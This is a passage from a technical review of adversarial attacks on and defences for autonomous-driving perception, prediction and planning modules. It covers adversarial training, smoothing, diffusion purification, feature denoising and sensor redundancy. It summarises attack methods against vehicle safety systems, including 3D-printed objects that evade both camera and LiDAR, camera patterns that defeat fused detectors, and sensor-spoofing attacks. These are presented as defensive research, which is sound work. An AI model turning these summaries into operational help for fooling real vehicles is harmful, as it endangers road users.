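| With invented trajectories as well | 2.14 | 3.69 |

Nearly all the extra robustness came from the better attack, and the other components mainly restored clean performance. On the full AgentFormer at the same budget, RobustTraj reduced the error under attack from 5.09 m to 2.73 m (46%) and raised the clean error from 1.86 m to 1.91 m. Plain adversarial training reduced the error under attack only to 3.81 m and raised the clean error to 2.52 m.

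### What the RobustTraj figures leave open

The 46% figure depends on an attack that can shift each past position almost freely. Cao and colleagues also tested a more constrained attack from earlier work. The undefended AgentFormer's error under that attack was only 2.62 m, and RobustTraj reduced it by 18%, to 2.14 m. The constrained attack is probably closer to what a driver can do with a real car.

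When the attack budget doubled from 0.5 m to 1 m, the undefended AgentFormer's error under attack rose from 5.09 m to 8.57 m. The error of the hardened version, trained separately for each budget, rose by only 0.13 m, to 2.86 m. Training with larger noise may have worked, but damage that hardly grows with the budget is also a warning sign of masked gradients. A different attack on the hardened model, such as one that averages gradients over many random codes, would help distinguish between these explanations.

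The test with a planner is the most relevant one for a driving system. Cao and colleagues connected AgentFormer to a planner that re-plans as the car moves and computed noise for a sequence of frames with ε = 1 m. The undefended predictor led to ten collisions and the hardened one to none. The ten cases are all crashes of the undefended system, so they exclude scenes where only the hardened system would crash. Even if they were a random sample of dangerous scenes, zero collisions in ten would be compatible with a true collision rate of about one in four. The other road users replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't react to the car.

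*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) describes an attack that RobustTraj does not consider, in which a driver changes both their past and future paths. The changed past path makes the predictor likely to forecast harmless motion, but the driver then hits the autonomous car. RobustTraj always trains the predictor to forecast the recorded future, which is the wrong target here because the driver no longer follows it.

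Other researchers have tried causal inference methods and adversarial training guided by semantic information. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists both and criticizes many studies for still assuming a white-box attacker.

### Averaging over random noise

Newer defences for predictors often use randomized smoothing. The car makes many copies of the past trajectories, adds different random noise to each, runs the predictor on all of them and combines the forecasts. Harmful noise has to be precise to work, so the random noise tends to disrupt it.

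In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) average 20 forecasts. They add the noise either to the positions or to the control inputs behind them, such as acceleration. Adding it to the control inputs keeps the noisy paths drivable. Their attacker also has to produce a drivable path. The table shows one of the better settings for each combination of two predictors and two datasets, which cover recorded German roundabouts (rounD) and left turns in a driving simulator (L-GAP). All four settings use noise of 0.25 m, and the errors are in metres.

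| Predictor and data | Clean | Clean, smoothed | 1 m attack | 1 m attack, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 | 0.376 | 6.335 | 1.104 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.471 | 2.057 | 2.020 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 | 0.494 | 0.747 | 0.569 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.164 | 2.952 | 1.428 |

The benefit ranges from very large to almost none. In the first row, the predictor was also trained with the noise, and its clean error more than tripled. The settings are also easy to get wrong. With control noise of 1 m and no retraining, smoothing raised Trajectron++'s error under a 0.25 m attack on rounD from 4.99 m to 10.60 m. The table uses the best setting, chosen after seeing the results, so it slightly overstates the method's benefit.

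### Guarantees for a predictor

Smoothing can also produce a certificate, a proof that noise within some radius can do no more than a stated amount of harm. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) derives guaranteed limits on the output of a smoothed predictor. In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from the single best forecast to all the forecasts a predictor might make.

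They call a forecast safe if its average distance from the true path is at most s. They then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the past trajectories many times and count how often the forecast is safe. If p is a cautious lower estimate of that probability and exceeds one half, the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ = 0.4 m and 9,900 of 10,000 noisy runs are safe. At the confidence level they use, p is about 0.986 and R about 0.9 m. For any disturbance smaller than that, at least half of the noisy runs would still be safe. Unlike a failed attack, this holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

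The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. For the pedestrian data measured in metres, s is 2 m in the main experiments, enough to confuse someone on the pavement with someone in the road. The radius is an ℓ2 norm over the whole history, so a typical certificate of 0.73 m, spread evenly over one pedestrian's eight past positions, lets each shift by only 0.26 m, and by less if the neighbours' histories change too.

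The calculation also needs the true future path, so it can certify recorded scenes but can't be used while the car is driving. Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy samples per scene in their main tests, while Schumann and colleagues ran 20. The effect on clean-data accuracy varied by model. With σ = 1 m, Trajectron++'s error fell from 0.29 m to 0.26 m, while MemoNet's rose from 0.21 m to 0.59 m.

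### A steering predictor in closed loop

At the control end of the pipeline, Dinashi (2026) attacked two modules separately in *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. One network finds the lane in the camera image and passes a lane mask to a second network, which predicts the steering angle from the mask and the image. The car drives in closed loop in CARLA. The attacks are white-box FGSM and PGD with ℓ∞ budgets. In one configuration, the image altered to fool the lane detector also reaches the steering predictor.

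The steering predictor was the main point of failure. Attacks on it quickly made the car fail, while attacks on the lane detector needed much larger budgets for a comparable effect. Computed noise could increase the steering error by orders of magnitude, but random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Dinashi then adversarially trained only the steering predictor, which became much less sensitive to gradient-based attacks, and the car drove more safely under attack.

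The full thesis is under a two-year embargo, and the public abstract gives no numbers for any of this. It also doesn't say whether hardening the steering predictor helps when an attack on the lane detector gives it a wrong lane mask. The result is consistent with MA2T's finding that freezing the late modules hurt most.

### Do hardened modules make a hardened system?

In the toy chain of three modules, hardening any one module helps, whatever the gains of the others. The gains were 2, 3 and 1.5, and noise of 0.1 at every input produced an output error of at most 1.5. If hardening halves the gain of one module, that limit falls to 1.05 for the first module, 0.825 for the second or 0.75 for the third. The last module is the best place to start in this chain because all the noise passes through it. The penalty on encoded changes in RobustTraj is meant to lower such a gain directly.

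A lower gain helps only while the input stays within the range that the training covered. A system-level guarantee would require showing that each module's output is wrong by at most b whenever its input is wrong by at most a, and that each b is no larger than the next module's a. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of robots and vehicles, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that perception errors grow as they pass through later stages, which is what happens when a module's b exceeds the next module's a.

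At present, the detector results can't be compared with the predictor's budget. The camouflage study and Darabi and colleagues report average precision, while RobustTraj's budget is in metres and assumes that the detector has found every car. A predictor hardened against shifts of 1 m has no defence when the detector misses a camouflaged Audi, which happens half the time. The planner also has to tolerate errors in the hardened predictor's own output. Under attack, the hardened AgentFormer's best forecast was still wrong by 2.86 m on average, a metre more than the undefended model's on clean data.

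Training modules separately also exposes them to the wrong noise, because the noise is chosen to raise each module's own loss. Suppose an altered image moves a parked car's box 0.3 m towards the lane. The detector's loss hardly changes, because the box is still nearly right, but the planner may swerve. Hardening the detector on its own loss is therefore unlikely to prevent such shifts. In MA2T's experiments, training on noise computed from each module's own loss worked less well than training on noise computed from the total loss. Those experiments used connected networks, but there is no obvious reason why separate modules would avoid the problem.

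Developers can partly remedy this by working from the sensors towards the controls. They harden the detector first, attack it again, and train the predictor on the errors that still get through, including missed cars. The predictor's remaining errors then set the perturbation budget for training the planner. The order matters because a hardened detector makes different mistakes from the old one. None of these studies followed this procedure. Dinashi tested a complete lane-keeping pipeline in closed loop but hardened only the steering predictor. Cao and colleagues attached a planner to their hardened predictor, but they added noise directly to the predictor's input, with no detector before it to block or amplify the noise.

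## Cleaning inputs and features before a module reads them

A developer can't adversarially train a module that a supplier delivers without its parameters, and retraining a large network takes a lot of computation even when it is possible. Purification instead cleans the module's input and leaves the module unchanged. A filter P takes the possibly attacked input x + δ and is designed to return something close to x, so the module computes f(P(x + δ)) instead of f(x + δ). In *LightPure*, Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024) recommend purification for cars, drones and robots for both reasons. They also put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, which made the classifier slightly more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images.

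### Simple filters

Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. If an attacker raises one pixel to 108 and its eight neighbours lie between 98 and 102, the median is about 100, so the blur removes the change. It also removes real details of that size, such as a distant brake light one pixel wide.

Bit-depth reduction rounds brightness to fewer levels. Three bits give eight levels, about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale. Values of 100 and 105 both become 109, so a change of 5 has no effect. But 90 and 92 lie on either side of a rounding boundary and become 73 and 109, so the filter turns a change of 2 into a change of 36.

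Randomisation resizes the image, pads its edges or adds noise, varying the amount each time. These changes disrupt the attack's precise pattern, as the noise in randomised smoothing does, but they also distort real objects, especially small ones.

### Diffusion purifiers

A learned denoiser is a network trained to turn disturbed images into clean ones. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) says this approach builds on an early finding that adversarial images mostly lie where ordinary training images are rare, so a denoiser can try to move them back towards more typical images. The first versions used image generators or autoencoders, which compress and rebuild an image. According to Khalili and colleagues, these versions usually did worse than adversarial training, particularly against attackers who knew about the denoiser.

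Most recent purifiers use diffusion models instead. The standard method, DiffPure, works as follows.

1. Choose a noise level t and add Gaussian noise ε to the attacked image:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

2. Let a network trained on clean images estimate the noise in the result, and remove a little of it.
3. Repeat until no noise should be left, then pass the image to the module.

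The factor ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. When it is 0.64, the image keeps 0.8 of its contrast and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, an attack of 8 brightness levels changes a pixel by about 0.06. The loss of contrast reduces this to 0.05, a twelfth of the noise's standard deviation. The denoiser can't detect such a small change in any single pixel, so it fills in what clean images usually contain.

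Real detail can vanish for the same reason, especially small objects. Suppose the difference between a car and the road behind it shrinks from 0.3 to 0.24, which is 0.4 standard deviations of the noise. Averaging over the car's pixels makes it stand out by 40 standard deviations if it covers 100 × 100 pixels, but by only 1.2 if it covers 3 × 3, in which case the denoiser may well replace it with road.

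Adding more noise removes more of the attack but also more of the image. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) measured this for a purifier called OSCP on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a PGD attack with 100 steps and a budget of 8 brightness levels.

| Noise level (of 1,000) | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, clean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43.4% | 81.2% |
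| 60 | 56.0% | 81.4% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 81.2% |
| 200 | 66.4% | 79.2% |
| 250 | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Noise up to level 100 did not reduce clean accuracy here. It would probably reduce accuracy at lower levels on road camera images, because ImageNet photographs tend to show one large object, while a driving system must also detect small ones.

The paper's image-quality figures imply a root-mean-square difference from the originals of about 5 brightness levels for the attacked images and about 16 for the purified ones, so the purifier altered the images more than the attack did. A classifier can often tolerate this because the changes were not chosen to mislead it, but a module that estimates distance from a few dozen pixels can tolerate less error.

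In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that adding equal noise everywhere damages pixels that needed no cleaning, so their method varies the noise across the image. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the best number of steps is hard to find and that purifiers do poorly against attacks with no limit on the size of the change. The camouflaged Audi and the road patch are such attacks. Their patterns are large and physically present in the scene, so a faithful reconstruction would keep them.

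### OpenPilot's distance to the car ahead

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested purification and adversarial training on the same driving tasks. The first task was estimating the distance to the vehicle ahead, which OpenPilot does with its Supercombo network. They altered the part of each frame in recorded drives that showed this vehicle, using random Gaussian noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) and CAP-Attack, which keeps updating a patch on that vehicle as the car drives.

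The table shows the average error in metres under Auto-PGD, the most damaging of the four attacks. Chen and colleagues measured errors against the predictions on clean images, not against the true distance. A positive error means the vehicle ahead seems further away than it should, which is the dangerous direction because the car may brake too late.

| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
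|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Median blur | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 | 7.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Randomisation | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
| Diffusion | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |
| Adversarial training, all four attacks mixed | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 |

Within 20 m, diffusion, randomisation and mixed adversarial training all removed more than 80% of the error. The remaining error of 5 m is still serious at this range, since it would make a car 10 m ahead seem 15 m ahead. Against CAP-Attack, diffusion left an error of 8.42 m and mixed training left 4.89 m.

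These are averages of signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. With randomisation, the errors are strongly positive below 20 m, average −0.20 m at 20–40 m, and are strongly negative above 40 m. The small average at 20–40 m probably reflects the bias changing sign in that range rather than accurate estimates.

The diffusion method, DiffPIR, alternates between denoising the image and pulling the result back towards the image it received. For plain denoising, the second step is a weighted average:

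$$x=\frac{y+\rho\,\hat{x}}{1+\rho}$$

Here y is the attacked image, x̂ is the denoised image and ρ sets their relative weights. With ρ = 3, a quarter of the result comes from the attacked image, which preserves detail but also retains some of the attack.

When the vehicle was 60–80 m away, purified images made it seem 3.8 to 5.3 m too close, regardless of which attack had been applied. The purifier itself is the likely cause, because random noise shifted the distance estimate by only 0.14 m without purification but by −5.27 m with it. Underestimating the gap is safer than overestimating it, but it can cause needless braking.

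The network given mixed adversarial training had one much larger error, −43.04 m at 60–80 m under random noise, which would place a vehicle 70 m ahead at 27 m. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training improved short-range estimates but worsened long-range ones. But the same network's errors at this distance were only 0.16 to 1.47 m under the three computed attacks, which are supposed to be harder to resist than random noise. A few frames with very large errors, or a misprint, would explain the figure better than a general weakness at long range.

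Under Auto-PGD at close range, a network trained only on random noise had an error of 7.43 m, while one trained on FGSM noise had an error of 16.83 m. This is also odd, because random noise is normally poor preparation for a computed attack. Chen and colleagues seem to have computed the attacked frames once, on the original network, and reused them to test the retrained ones, which may explain the result. Almost any retraining can make noise computed for the old parameters less effective, so a new attack computed on the retrained network would probably cause larger errors.

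### Stop signs

The second task was detecting stop signs with YOLOv8. This task used RP2 instead of CAP-Attack. RP2 computes patterns that an attacker could print and stick on a sign. The scores are average precision in percent.

| Defence | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.49 | 72.65 | 95.09 | 88.97 |
| Median blur | 94.64 | 85.49 | 98.84 | 89.54 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 70.17 | 74.04 | 93.82 | 88.97 |
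| Randomisation | 82.95 | 75.58 | 93.37 | 87.39 |
| Diffusion | 99.45 | 97.81 | 99.50 | 93.74 |
| Adversarial training, all four attacks mixed | 90.57 | 88.63 | 87.90 | 81.95 |

Diffusion gave the best score in every column. Detecting a sign requires less precision than measuring a distance, so small errors in the reconstruction matter less. Mixed adversarial training helped against random noise and FGSM, but under the other two attacks the detector scored about seven points lower than it did with no defence. The comparison is rough because this training used only 104 images from each attack and the test set was similarly small. Training on RP2 alone was worse still, with a score of 40.78 under FGSM.

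Auto-PGD did far less damage than random noise, so either the attacks had different budgets or the search failed. The high scores in the Auto-PGD column are therefore weak evidence that any defence works.

Chen and colleagues also tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image. It adds no delay while the car is driving. It scored 90 to 93 against RP2, close to diffusion's scores, but only 76 to 80 against FGSM.

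### Purification delay

The simple filters took about 20 milliseconds per image and DiffPIR took one to two seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 cm while a simple filter runs and 14 to 28 m while DiffPIR runs. It could hit a stationary vehicle 20 m ahead before DiffPIR finishes cleaning the image. Adversarial training adds no such delay, which is one reason Chen and colleagues favour it even though diffusion scored better on stop signs.

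Newer purifiers need far fewer steps. OSCP uses a consistency model, a network trained to map an image at any noise level directly to the clean image. An edge map of the attacked image helps it preserve shapes. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) uses a similar design with edge maps at several levels of blur, because adversarial noise can also corrupt the edges. Khalili and colleagues' LightPure adds noise in one step and removes it in another, using an image generator in place of the usual denoiser.

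| Purifier | Images | Time per image | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPIR | Road images | 1–2 s | 14–28 m |
| LightPure, on a small embedded computer | 32 × 32 pixels | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| DBLP | ImageNet photographs | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| OSCP | ImageNet photographs | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| OSCP | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 0.5 s | 6.9 m |

These times are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues measured 0.8 s for OSCP and 53 s for DiffPure, while the OSCP paper reports 0.1 s and 11 s. The LightPure time also includes the classifier.

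None of these purifiers is fast enough for a full set of car cameras on one processor. A nuScenes frame has six images of 1.44 million pixels each. If OSCP's time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, cleaning all six would take about four seconds, during which the car travels 57 m. Shrinking the images would reduce the delay but lose distant objects.

The faster purifiers are also less independent of the module they protect. OSCP and DBLP both train on attacks against a particular classifier, and LightPure needs separate training for each dataset. OSCP and DBLP also protected other classifiers, so this may not be a serious limitation.

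### Filters in front of newer planners

Bouzidi and colleagues put three simple filters in front of the four planners they had attacked: random colour changes, smoothing and Gaussian noise. They applied each filter to all three camera views, although the attack had altered only the front one. The table shows how far the combined NAVSIM score fell compared with clean driving.

| Planner | No filter | Colour changes | Smoothing | Gaussian noise |
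|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 57.84% | 45.89% | 33.01% | 41.23% |
| GTRS-DP | 73.77% | 71.23% | 72.67% | 65.41% |
| GTRS-Aug | 65.13% | 60.28% | 62.84% | 61.40% |
| GTRS-Dense | 46.62% | 47.47% | 45.97% | 50.92% |

Smoothing helped DiffusionDrive most, but its plans still caused collisions in 27% of scenarios, compared with 44% without a filter and under 1% on clean images. GTRS-DP's score still fell by 65% to 73%, and GTRS-Dense did slightly worse with Gaussian noise as the filter than with no filter. Bouzidi and colleagues don't report scores for clean images with the filters on, so we can't tell how much of the remaining loss comes from the filters.

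Another of their tests may explain why filters helped GTRS-DP so little. They computed one noise pattern in advance and added it to every frame, and GTRS-DP's score fell by 75.60%, slightly more than with noise computed for each frame. A pattern that works on thousands of different images doesn't depend on exact pixel values, so mild smoothing or extra noise is unlikely to disable it.

### Attacking the filter and the module together

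An attacker who knows about a filter P can treat it as the first layer of the module f and compute noise for f(P(x)) instead of f(x). Neither Chen and colleagues nor Bouzidi and colleagues describe such an attack.

The toy planner from earlier, f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂, shows the difference. The worst noise for the unprotected planner, (+0.1, −0.1), shifts the output by 0.5 m. If a filter replaces both inputs with their average, the two changes cancel and this noise has no effect. But the filter and planner together compute 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the worst noise for this system, (+0.1, +0.1), shifts the output by 0.1 m. The filter therefore reduces the largest possible shift by four-fifths, whereas testing only the original noise would suggest that it removes the shift entirely. The filter also changes the output for the clean input (1.0, 0.5) from 2.0 m to 0.75 m, and this 1.25 m error is larger than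 the 0.5 m shift the attack caused without the filter.

Real filters make this kind of attack harder to compute but seldom prevent it. Bit-depth reduction is a form of rounding, so the gradient trick described earlier gets past it. If the filter is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws (Khalili and colleagues use 20 in their tests). Computing gradients through a diffusion purifier with many steps takes a lot of memory. According to Khalili and colleagues, earlier tests saved memory with an approximate gradient prone to numerical errors, which made the purifiers look more robust than they were.

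Published scores for DiffPure show how much the choice of attack can affect measured accuracy. With a budget of 4 brightness levels and the same type of classifier, OSCP's paper reports 73.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Huang and colleagues list 42.9% under 100-step PGD, even though AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack. Most likely, only the PGD test attacked the purifier along with the classifier. Huang and colleagues' table compares the 42.9% with 73.9% for OSCP and 75.6% for DBLP. If those two scores come from attacks on the classifier alone, the ranking is unfair to DiffPure.

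Both papers also report results under Diff-PGD, an attack designed to get past diffusion purifiers. With changes limited to 8 brightness levels, Diff-PGD lowered OSCP's accuracy on the ResNet-50 classifier to 59.0% in 10 steps. Ordinary PGD at the same noise level took 100 steps and lowered it only to 68.4%. Under Diff-PGD, DBLP reached 63.0% and DiffPure 53.8%. On a vision transformer, a different type of classifier, accuracy fell to 38.2% for DBLP, 34.1% for OSCP and 16.6% for DiffPure.

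Purification may still have an advantage when the attacker uses a different kind of noise from the one used in training. Huang and colleagues compared DBLP on CIFAR-10 with networks adversarially trained on ℓ∞ noise. The best of these networks scored 70.7% under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 58.4% for DBLP. But it scored only 8.5% under ℓ1 attacks and 29.0% under ℓ2 attacks, while DBLP scored 64.4% and 59.4%. The size of this advantage is uncertain unless the attacks on DBLP accounted for the purifier.

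### Denoising the features between modules

An image filter can't remove noise that enters after the camera stage, so a denoiser D for internal perturbations has to sit at the interface between modules. A developer could record the features h that a module produces from clean images, add noise δ, and train D to make ‖D(h + δ) − h‖² small. While the car is driving, D would clean each feature vector before the next module reads it, whether the noise came from an altered image or from tampering inside the computer.

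The filters tested by Chen and colleagues and by Bouzidi and colleagues all work on camera images, so neither group tested cleaning the features passed between modules. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier defence, the high-level representation guided denoiser, which also cleans the image but uses the protected network's features to judge the result. They add that most existing defences either haven't been studied directly on driving perception or are still tailored to image classification.

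OSCP and DBLP offer some indirect support for the idea because both run their diffusion model on the compressed vectors of an image autoencoder, so diffusion can clean vectors as well as pixels. Khalili and colleagues chose to work on pixels because compression can obscure details that the purifier needs. A denoiser at a driving interface would also have to learn what the features of its particular network normally look like. Developers would probably have to retrain the denoiser each time they retrained the network, which would make purification much less convenient.

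Distance from the clean features may also be the wrong target. One of Bouzidi and colleagues' comparison attacks pushed the image features as far as possible from their clean values. DiffusionDrive's score barely moved, from 0.91 to 0.92, while an attack on the plan itself with the same budget cut it to 0.37. A denoiser trained only to restore features could remove large, harmless changes and leave small, dangerous ones. Adding the effect on the plan to its training loss should help:

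$$L=\|D(h+\delta)-h\|^2+\lambda\,\|g(D(h+\delta))-g(h)\|^2$$

Here g is the rest of the network, from the interface to the planned path, and λ sets the weight given to the plan. The later modules' parameters stay fixed, but the developer needs access to their gradients, so this version wouldn't work for a module that a supplier delivers as a black box.

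## Redundancy and cross-checks among sensors, models and vehicles

A filter or denoiser must estimate what the undisturbed data looked like. Redundancy gives the car a second source of the same information to compare with the first.

The second source can be another sensor. A camera and a LiDAR scanner can both detect obstacles, and in the simplest design a rule matches their bounding boxes and determines which sensor's output to use when only one reports an object. Most recent detectors instead merge the features of both sensors inside one network. That network outputs a single answer, so the car can't detect disagreements between its sensors.

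A developer can run several networks on the same task and combine their outputs by vote. Another option is a consistency check, which compares data that should agree, such as overlapping camera views, successive frames, or one module's bounding boxes and another's occupancy map. A failed check raises an alarm, and the car can discard the data, switch to a backup controller or stop.

The choice of voting rule matters a lot. As an example with invented numbers, suppose detectors err independently, and each misses 10% of real obstacles and reports a phantom in 2% of clear scenes.

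| The car brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Missed obstacles | Braking for phantoms |
|---|---|---|
| Its only detector | 10% | 2% |
| Either of two detectors | 1% | 4% |
| Both of two detectors | 19% | 0.04% |
| At least two of three detectors | 2.8% | 0.12% |

Using two detectors can reduce either the car's misses or its false detections, but not both. Adding a third reduces both, as long as the detectors' errors are independent.

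### When detectors fail together

If two detectors each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

$$P(\text{both fail})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two detectors each fail 10% of the time (p = 0.1) and their failures are independent (ρ = 0), both fail together 1% of the time. If their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both fail 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of the time, which halves the benefit of adding the second detector. With ρ = 1, they always fail together, so the second detector provides no benefit.

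Correlations of this size are realistic. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports error correlations for pairs of small networks trained to classify handwritten letters and small photographs. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from separate images. Using different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference.

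The most diverse pair of letter classifiers had an average error rate of 10.4%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.58. By the formula, both were wrong on about 6.5% of the images, so the second network still helped, but far less than if their errors had been independent, which would have given 1.1%. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation further but didn't remove it.

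Safety arguments based on redundancy are very sensitive to the correlation between subsystems. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly proving perception safe would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce that to about 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 would raise it to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough would take roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly.

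These were accidental errors on toy problems. An attacker looks for noise that makes both detectors fail at once, so a correlation measured on ordinary data probably underestimates how often they would fail together under attack.

### One object that hides from camera and LiDAR

The usual case for sensor fusion as a defence assumes that nobody can deceive all the sensors at once. A sticker changes what the camera records but not the shape LiDAR measures, and a laser aimed at the LiDAR has not been shown to fool camera detectors. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attacked both sensors at once by changing an object's shape, which alters both the image and the point cloud.

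An attacker starts with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulates how it appears to each sensor. Because the simulation is differentiable, the attacker can compute how moving each point on the surface affects the detectors and adjust the shape until both miss it. The resulting object looks like a slightly worn or broken cone and can be made with a 3D printer.

The attack succeeded against the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware in more than 91% of cases for every type of object. In a simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. A LiDAR scanner on a real car missed the printed object in 107 of 108 frames. The real-world evidence for deceiving both sensors is weaker because it comes from a miniature set-up. There, the object escaped detection in 85% to 90% of 20 positions.

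Computing these objects requires full knowledge of a fusion algorithm, but not always the one under attack, because objects computed for one algorithm deceived another about 75% of the time. Adding a second, different algorithm would therefore catch some of these objects, though an attacker who knew about it could compute objects against both.

### Attacks on one sensor that break the fused detector

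An attacker often doesn't need to target both sensors. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) attacks six camera-LiDAR fusion detectors through their camera images alone. One attack puts a printed pattern on the road to hide everything near it, and the other puts a pattern on an object to hide that object. The table shows mean average precision for the first attack and the detector's confidence in the target object for the second. It also includes BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, for comparison.

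| Detector | Precision, clean | Precision, pattern on road | Target confidence, clean | Target confidence, pattern on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
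| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The pattern on the road did not affect four of the six fusion detectors. It also did not affect BEVFormer, which has no LiDAR, so resistance to the pattern does not require LiDAR. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to which parts of the image influence a detector. The whole scene influences the two vulnerable models, while the others respond mainly to the objects themselves.

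When the pattern was on the object, the fusion detectors kept 21% of their confidence on average, compared with 10% for BEVFormer. This is a small improvement given that the LiDAR data was intact and that LiDAR-only detectors usually outperform camera-only ones. The attack also worked on photographs of real pedestrians combined with recorded LiDAR data, lowering confidence from 0.67 to 0.22.

A separate LiDAR detector running alongside the fused one would probably still have found these objects, and the car could have detected the conflict between their outputs. This is a reason to keep at least one detector outside the fusion network, even if the fused detector is more accurate on clean data. A separate LiDAR detector doesn't help against the altered cone.

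### AD²: checking three cameras and two frames

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested what camera attacks do to complete driving systems and then built a detector for them. The two systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, both combine cameras with LiDAR. They drove a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic in CARLA, at 20 frames per second, while one of three attacks altered the camera images:

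- Poltergeist uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. The researchers simulated the blur.
- SNAL adds faint patterns that make object detectors report ghost objects.
- ESIA uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the image.

None of the attacks needs access to the driving system's parameters. Without an attack, Transfuser's driving score was 100 and Interfuser's was 74.2. The table gives the scores for attacks on every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, with SNAL and ESIA at their stronger settings.

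| Attack | Transfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poltergeist | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| SNAL | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| ESIA | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

Constant blur ruined both systems even though their LiDAR was working normally. The other results are much less certain. Transfuser had a perfect score with ESIA on every fourth frame, and Interfuser scored higher with ESIA on every eleventh frame than with no attack. On a single route, one collision more or less changes the score a lot, so chance differences in traffic matter. The researchers attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its rule-based safety controller.

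The AD² detector runs alongside the driving system and doesn't need access to its internal features. It takes the left, centre and right camera images from the current and previous frames. A small network turns each image into 64 numbers. One attention module then compares the three overlapping views, and another compares the two frames. The detector outputs either "benign" or the name of one of the three attacks.

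AD² correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training, including 1,780 benign ones. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a desktop graphics card. CyberDet, an earlier and much larger detector, was 98.1% accurate and took 0.26 milliseconds.

AD²'s perfect score is less impressive because its training set contains the same three attacks as the test. A method trained only on clean images recognised the blur but barely separated the other two attacks from clean driving, so we have little reason to expect AD² to recognise a fourth type outside its training set. Sahu and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would require very precise sound or radio signals, which is plausible for Poltergeist and ESIA but not for SNAL, whose noise is digital.

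This kind of check finds no inconsistency when an attacker alters a physical object. The altered cone really is on the road, so it appears in the right place in every camera and every frame.

### The cost of a false alarm

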